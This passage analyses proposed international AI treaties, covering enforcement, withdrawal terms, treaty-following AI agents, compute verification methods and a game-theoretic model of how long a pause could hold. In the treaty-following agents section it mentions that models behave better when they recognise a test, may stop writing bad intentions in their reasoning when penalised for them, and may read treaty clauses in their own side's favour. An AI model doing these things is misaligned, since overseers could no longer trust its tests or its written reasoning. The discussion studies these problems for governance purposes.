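Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international body would certify that countries meet common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Such a rule could cover chatbots and other services sold under a developer's name, but not a pump or a medicine that engineers had designed with a banned model, because nothing in the finished product would show that the model had been used. Members of the Montreal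 Protocol had the same problem with goods made using CFCs.

### Who decides that someone has cheated

Under the MIRI draft, a member that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the member can turn to the Executive Council, which can order an inspection, make the accused member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend that members use force. The council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so each could block a finding against itself.

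Scher and colleagues took their challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and made them faster, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But they reversed the convention's most important rule, which makes inspection the default, as snapback did with sanctions. Under their draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every council member agrees. The accused country would also have to approve the individual inspectors.

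Any declared training run between the two limits needs written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Either country could therefore veto the other's declared runs in this range, even though it could not use the council to get inside a secret site.

The draft relies on intelligence agencies to find secret sites and, in the end, on individual members to act against them. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, it would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. It would also have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other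 members would promise in advance not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus.

Enforcing a treaty through air strikes on data centres, backed by states' promises not to retaliate, might work against a small country. But a nuclear power that had just lost its data centres would have strong reason to break its promise, and nobody could enforce it. Between the United States and China, the more believable penalty is that the other side would resume its own programme, which is also the threat that supported the missile treaties.

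Smaller members would have less say under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose than under some older treaties. Its council could amend the agreement without their votes and order them to surrender hardware, whereas the Montreal Protocol gives developing countries a real say in tightening its limits. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow and defend its small size as a way to act quickly. That speed may justify denying smaller members a vote, but it also gives them less reason to trust the council's decisions.

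Scholefield and colleagues would make each government responsible for enforcing the rules on its own territory. They suggest that an international institution carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they do not say who would judge a government that let its own companies cheat.

### Leaving, and lifting the limits

The MIRI draft has no end date. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice by citing "extraordinary events", as in the nuclear treaties. During that year it would have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to sites abroad that the council approved, or permanently disable them. After it left, other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

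These terms go well beyond anything in earlier treaties. The United States would have to dismantle most of its AI industry before it could withdraw. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI elsewhere presents North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with such countries. The clause would mostly help other states identify a country as a threat if it kept its chips. It could also deter governments from signing, because they could not leave if the treaty turned out badly.

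Scher and colleagues mention stronger alternatives: switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would make the penalty for leaving automatic, but it would also let a rival turn off part of a country's economy during an unrelated crisis.

Finke assumes that no such switches exist and that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Harsh exit terms would then be hard to enforce, and a state that felt trapped would be more likely to cheat. Finke therefore recommends a mild clause that would let a party withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

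The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the members and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could withdraw by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short for an international agreement. In a sample of 86 agreements, about 28% had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out, partly because the Washington naval treaty, which allowed no early exit, was relatively successful.

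Four months' notice of withdrawal suits a member that fears an outsider, but it gives members much less protection from each other. If China or the United States gave notice, it would already have its data centres, and the other members would have only four months to respond. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires 12 months' notice, and a state at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends, but no nuclear-armed state has accepted those terms.

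None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies how members would know that it had achieved its purpose. An AI agreement needs such a rule more than most, because members would give up large benefits for as long as it lasted. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including years of success in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend) and expert agreement that the methods work.

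Tests that could show this are hard to design. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Counting accidents would be simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the limits in place could cause accidents on purpose, and a good record with today's models would be weak evidence about stronger ones.

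Finke would therefore postpone the decision. The cap would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. This makes the treaty easier to sign, since no government has to accept in 2026 a test that nobody has devised yet. But a party that wanted the cap to end could simply refuse to agree until it expired. Developers who expected it to expire could also spend the last months preparing to exceed it, as Japan did when it designed the *Yamato*.

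The Conditional AI Safety Treaty includes no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, its members would presumably have no right to withdraw. In practice, omitting the clause would probably not bind a great power any more tightly than including one.

### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different approach, in which governments use AI agents (systems that carry out instructions on their own) that obey orders unless an order would breach a particular treaty. The idea extends earlier work on agents that follow domestic law.

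If a treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids and an officer told an AI agent to disable a foreign dam, the agent would first look for treaty provisions that might apply. It would work out whether "power grid" covers a dam that generates electricity, consulting other law or the rulings of an agreed tribunal if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the chance that the attack would breach the treaty. If that chance was higher than the treaty allowed, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

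One argument for building AI agents that follow treaties is that ordinary agents could make treaties less reliable than they are now. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them, and they may fear prosecution. An AI agent that obeys its government regardless of the law would lack these restraints. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people asked humans or machines to cheat for them, and the machines complied much more often. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but a programme run largely by software would have fewer people who could defect.

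If treaty-following agents worked, they could ease the transparency-security trade-off. A government would need to monitor its rival's agents less if it knew they would refuse forbidden work. Agents could also carry out promises that a later government might prefer to drop, such as sharing the profits from AI with countries that had fallen behind.

AI systems already handle legal argument fairly well. In 2025, AI-written arguments submitted anonymously to a leading international law competition for students earned average to superior scores, and a few were nearly perfect. But a good answer does not show how the system reached it. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international law and then fail to use it. The models had searched the literature in general, including reports by non-profit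 groups, instead of looking for evidence of what states do and what they believe the law requires.

Models can also behave better when they recognize a test, and if developers penalize bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, the model may learn not to write them down. Because training rewards models for pleasing their users, each side's agents might read an ambiguous clause in their own government's favour. *Treaty-Following AI* considers a practical standard under which the parties would test the agents until both accepted their answers, whether or not the agents reasoned like lawyers.

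Even if the agents worked perfectly, each government would still face the harder problem of convincing its rival that they did. Both could publish their agents' instructions, but each would have to confirm that the other's agents were actually given those instructions and kept them. That might require access to military computers, which brings back the trade-off the agents were supposed to ease. A government could also show inspectors law-abiding agents while running others elsewhere, much as Iraq showed the IAEA its declared nuclear material while concealing other nuclear work.

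Some breaches would be easier to notice than others. A country would know at once if promised payments stopped. If its power grid were attacked, it might not be able to tell whether an AI agent was responsible, or whose. A rival's agents could do banned AI research on an internal network for a long time without the country finding out.

For now, treaty-following agents look more useful against accidental or unauthorized breaches than against a government that means to cheat. That still has some value, because a government that wants to comply has to control its own agents. Treaty-following agents might suit the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, where each side may worry almost as much about its own systems as about the other's.

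### Objections to a halt

The country that is ahead would give up its lead. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues list losing it among the drawbacks of their plan. They argue that a lead is worthless if superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should justify a halt. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

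The reply is a better explanation of why governments might want a treaty than of why they would keep it. Suppose a government values a lasting halt at 100, sole possession of superintelligence at 210, and either losing the race or a catastrophe at 0. If the technology is safe, an open race with even odds is worth 105, slightly more than a halt. A 10% chance of catastrophe lowers this to about 95, so the government prefers to sign. But if it signs and then builds superintelligence in secret, with no competitor and no risk of discovery, it can expect 189. It prefers a halt to an open race once the chance of catastrophe passes about 5%, but it prefers a halt to cheating only once that chance passes 52%. (The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds does not depend on the exact figures.) A treaty between governments that saw the danger as real but modest would therefore need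 strong monitoring.

A halt would also give up many of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the treaty would exempt medicine, self-driving cars and other specialized uses. This would reduce the loss, but general-purpose models would stop improving, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues also assume that existing models are safe to keep using. In August 2025 they saw no clear sign that those models could do much to advance superintelligence, but models now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can automate much of its own development, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

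Some critics would rather wait until the danger is clearer, or rely on better defences. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that in some fields attackers may keep an advantage over defenders, as they might with biological weapons. Their first argument is stronger. Their confidence that at least one new technology would be too dangerous to defend against rests on guesses about what superintelligence could invent.

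Others worry that the treaty would concentrate power, because it would put nearly all large chip clusters under monitoring and have American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this, but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is neither, the treaty would impose surveillance to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

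The most serious objection is that enforcement could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that states will act in self-defence regardless of a treaty's terms, so it is better to state openly what would provoke an attack and to limit its scope. An explicit warning may well deter some governments, but the precedents Scher and colleagues cite are less encouraging than they suggest. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 after Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks on that country in 2025. Software would be easier to hide than weapons programmes or uranium, and a government acting on a suspicion of secret AI work might have even less reliable evidence.

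## Whether a breach of an AI agreement could be found and answered in time

Inspectors at a suspected AI site might learn little from looking at it. The IAEA can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. Most proposals for checking AI agreements therefore start with the chips and try to account for how their owners used them.

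### What outsiders can see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared work is what its owner says it is and checking that nobody is doing undeclared work, either on known chips or at hidden sites. It lists six sources of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A party that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point, so checking declared data centres perfectly achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build.

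New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them, but existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses these counts and suggests that researchers could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

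Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify this way because their cooling equipment is more ordinary.

| Nvidia H100 chips at the site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, odd for so small a building | About a day |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
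| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 4 months |

The last column applies the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ operations. Satellites would be little help in enforcing it. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier using satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it, and a container too small to be identified this way could exceed the limit in four months. Satellites would be much more useful for enforcing the limit of 10²⁷ in some other proposals, because even 10,000 chips would need about three years to reach it. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in the test, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips, and perhaps as many as 100,000.

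Electricity records have a similar limit, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a high, steady load day and night, as data centres do. Insiders may be a better source for medium-sized sites, as they were for the Soviet germ programme, which defectors exposed. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower schemes need no new technology, but that nobody knows how well they would work, because the outcome depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

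### Checking a computation without revealing it

For declared sites, inspectors could do much more. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, describe a way to check a computation while keeping its contents secret. Combined with some of the methods in Baker and colleagues' paper, an American check on a Chinese training run might go like this:

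1. China declares its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors count them, and cameras show whether anyone moves them.
2. During training, monitoring hardware turns the data passing through the machines into cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. It reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone who later sees the file can confirm that it is the same one. The inspectors receive the strings, and China keeps the data, the code and the saved copies of the model.
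3. The inspectors pick some stretches of the run at random. China takes the files for those stretches to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
4. Computers there recompute the strings to confirm that these are the original files. They then start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the declared training, and check that the result roughly matches the next saved copy.
5. The same computers run whatever tests the treaty requires. Only the results leave the building.
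6. Finally, the inspectors add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time, using power sensors to estimate how busy they were.

Random checks are efficient here. If China had falsified 5% of the stretches and inspectors checked 50, they would have a 92% chance of picking at least one falsified stretch. They might still fail to recognize it, because a cheater may be able to invent files that pass the re-run without having done the original work. Baker and colleagues describe further tests for this but treat the problem as unsolved.

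The final step has the same difficulty as accounting for plutonium. Ten thousand H100s working for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 of them, or 4%, so inspectors could miss a banned run of that size unless their accounts were accurate to within 4%. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly for this reason.

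China would not want to reveal its models, and Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that the United States might not want to reveal its tests. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. In the neutral data centre, neither government sees the other's files. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and secure the computers while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building. Human inspectors would remember what they saw, so a program does the inspecting instead, and both governments can read it line by line beforehand to confirm that it will report only a pass or a fail. If this worked, it would remove much of the trade-off between transparency and security that limited inspections of missiles and palaces.

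### What already works

Parts of the scheme exist. The British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have run code that all of them could inspect on data that each kept private. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's inputs. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a great power trying hard to break it. An example from Baker and colleagues supports his caution. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules.

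Harack and colleagues' alternative is to leave the chips alone and attach new devices to the network cables between them. Such devices can be simple enough for both governments to take apart and examine, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them within months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method of this kind but does not cover undeclared chips.

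Power sensors have also given good results in the laboratory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to a chip's power supply and recorded the pattern of the chip's declared work, so that anything else would raise an alarm. The sensor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds. But the test used a single chip and a small model, and the cheating did not adapt to the detector, whereas a government would have time to look for a disguise that worked.

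The tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari (2026) rated twenty hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and put meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of training and built-in enforcement among the least mature. Chip meters might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. Nobody has built a neutral data centre that rival powers would trust with their best models. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious work.

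An agreement signed sooner would have to rely on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, since inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost at once. But this brings back the trade-off, because inspectors need to see more when the devices can do less. Governments could also practise verification before there is a treaty, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls as a trial. Auditors already know how to tour a data centre by video, but audits of the computing that cloud companies sell to their customers would be new.

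### What would escape

Improvements in algorithms are the hardest thing to monitor, because researchers can have ideas anywhere and test many of them on a few chips. Each improvement lets a smaller site do the same forbidden work. If algorithms keep getting about three times more efficient each year, as they have recently, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, and the site's cooling could look like a hospital's. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's report, lists better algorithms and training spread across many sites as core difficulties.

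Developers can split training across several modest data centres instead of using one large one. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can flow in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could keep fast internal links, but its outside connection would be just fast enough to send text to customers and too slow for the constant updates that joint training normally needs. This could work at declared sites, but nobody would be there to install the limit at hidden ones, so they conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

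Verifying AI in military devices is not feasible for now. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years of effort, because the devices move around and armies will not let rivals examine them. Vaynman and Volpe are similarly pessimistic about technologies that are widely used and whose purposes are hard to tell apart. Large data centres are more promising because they can be kept separate from an army's other assets. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep them away from military sites so that later inspections would expose less.

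### How much monitoring a pause needs

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse doubt that anyone can set a schedule this way for AI, because nobody can reliably predict when a new ability will appear. Gan's model of two AI powers in a pause shows what calculating such a schedule would involve and which quantities matter most.

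A leader and a follower agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. In the main example, each values survival at 1, sole control of advanced AI at 4, and shared control at 2. Developing AI lowers a party's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks out, and the rival does not respond in time | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
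| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. If monitoring reveals a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme. The threat to restart is credible because that country gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

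If q is the chance of finding a breakout in time, a party that cheats gets 1.0 with probability q and 3.2 otherwise, or 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Cheating has no advantage when this average is no more than the 2.5 a party gets by complying, so q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The other 68% of breakouts would succeed. This much detection is still enough to deter, because a country that cheats successfully gains only 0.7 over what it already had, while one that fails loses 1.5. This deterrence works on a government that calculates correctly and agrees with these payoffs. It gives little protection against one that is reckless or that values control more than its rival thinks. Cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring and, at Gan's prices, would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause.

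Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month. Over a response window of w months, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32% when mw = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, so the least monitoring that deters is

m = 0.383/w

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 to deter a breakout, or one finding every 31 months on average. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the pause is worth to it. Cooperation beats racing by 1.5, and monitoring costs 27m, so m can be no higher than 1.5/27 = 0.056. The minimum m, which is 0.383 divided by the window, reaches this maximum when the window is 6.89 months. With any shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement's benefit.

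### Why the pause fails at month 18.9

The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had paused, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower began a secret programme on the first day of the pause, the leader would have those 12 months to notice and restart.

But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, so a breakout launched later starts from the same place but goes faster.

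| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the pause is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it could get by racing, so neither will keep pausing. Nobody has cheated and the leader is as far ahead as it was at the start, so an observer who compared the two countries' models would see no warning. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause for five years, more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

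The date moves a good deal with the terms of the agreement and the balance between the rivals.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
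| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts for practically the whole 36 months, because a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the planned restart. Matching safety research also helps because it makes the pause safer, which raises its value and lowers the temptation to leave. A disputes procedure as long as the Iran deal's snapback, about 65 days, would shorten the agreement by eight months.

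### Testing the assumptions

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and other plausible values change more than the date at which the agreement fails. The AI Futures Project puts the risk of catastrophe from full-speed development at 75%, and in Gan's model, calibrated to that figure, the risk is 80% if both countries race. At those risks, the leader would rather be overtaken than start a race, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring would deter a breach. The threat starts to work only after about six months of safety research, when a race has become survivable enough, and the agreement still fails by month 10.4. The governments most afraid of AI may therefore want a pause most but be least able to enforce one by threatening to race. They would need some other penalty, such as cutting off access to chips.

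In the model, the moment when the follower overtakes the leader is also decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated for the whole pause would pass the frozen leader, but after restarting, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first, at about month 40. A breakout is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for cyberattacks. If governments saw it that way, a pause would be considerably safer than the main example suggests.

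The price of 27 covers only resources such as staff and equipment. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that the secrets revealed to inspectors are often a larger loss. Under Gan's formula, the agreement is impossible from the first day if monitoring costs more than 47 per unit, so revealing secrets worth three-quarters of the inspection budget would rule it out. This is a good reason to fund the neutral data centre before anyone negotiates a pause.

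The model treats every finding of a breach as true and public, but few findings in the history of arms control have been both. American officials knew about Russia's 9M729 missile for years before they could explain their evidence openly. If a leader needed six months to convince itself and its allies that a breach had occurred, it would lose most of the time it had to respond.

Finally, the analysis treats each country as a single player, but in practice a company might cheat without its government's knowledge, or with its quiet approval. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report breaches on their own territory, so that silence would count as evidence of complicity. A third country that had not signed would cause more trouble, because the two signatories' monitoring of each other would not stop it from catching up. A new president might also value the pause differently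 from the one who agreed to it.

### How quickly followers catch up

No leader has yet stopped, so nobody has measured how long a follower would take to catch up. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The lag is close to other estimates of the American lead over China, such as Finke's seven months. The catch-up time is much less certain, because it depends on whether the follower keeps up by copying the leader or by doing its own research. A follower that relied on its own research would catch up in six months or less, and the agreement could never begin.

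The main example assumes that the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. Epoch AI's chip counts suggest that this is too low for China, which has 1.12 million chips by those counts, about 6% of what the rest of the world has. By Gan's square-root rule, that gives China about 24% of the leader's research capacity, compared with 13% in the main example. In Gan's nearest case, at 27%, the last date is month 8. The comparison is rough because it treats the rest of the world as the leader and ignores differences between chips. Counting only American chips as the leader's would make the date even earlier.

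The overall speed of AI progress seems to have little effect on how long an agreement lasts. In October 2026 the AI Futures Project's median forecasts gave 9 to 18 months between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, with a one-in-ten chance that it takes years longer. Gan's main example uses 18 months, and doubling this moves the end of the pause only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. An agreement ends sooner when computing power grows during the pause and a rival is able to use it.

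Better security could slow the follower somewhat. If the leader halved the rate at which its methods leak, the follower's initial catch-up time would rise from 12 months to nearly 15.

### Limiting chips as well

The response window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty could try to stop that growth. With Gan's other figures unchanged and no new computing power, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted. Slower growth would help too. If computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, catch-up time would not fall to 6.89 months until roughly month 42, after the pause had ended.

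A limit on production is also one of the easier rules to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is impossible for now, because such plants are too large and complex. They also think governments could halt production altogether if they had to. Hidden stocks of chips made before the treaty would remain but would not grow.

The drawback is that the same chips also serve customers, so a freeze would ration medical, scientific and commercial uses of existing models just as demand for them was rising. This would make the pause less attractive to keep. Suppose the lost services reduced the value of cooperation to each country from 2.5 to 2.0. The shortest workable response window would then rise from 6.89 months to about 21, longer than the 15 that the freeze provides, and the agreement would fail on the first day. Slowing production may therefore be wiser than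 stopping it. Baker and colleagues regard limits on manufacturing as a costly way to gain time for building defences, because they doubt that any agreement can keep AI below a given level of ability forever.

Better algorithms would also undo part of the benefit. Gan assumes that capabilities stop advancing entirely if the parties comply with the pause, but university researchers and countries outside the treaty might continue to publish more efficient methods. If efficiency tripled each year, the effect would be roughly the same as doubling the number of chips every seven or eight months. The pause would then fail at about month 25, even if the number of chips were frozen. If the number of chips also kept doubling every six months, effective computing power would double about every three and a half months, and the agreement might last less than a year.
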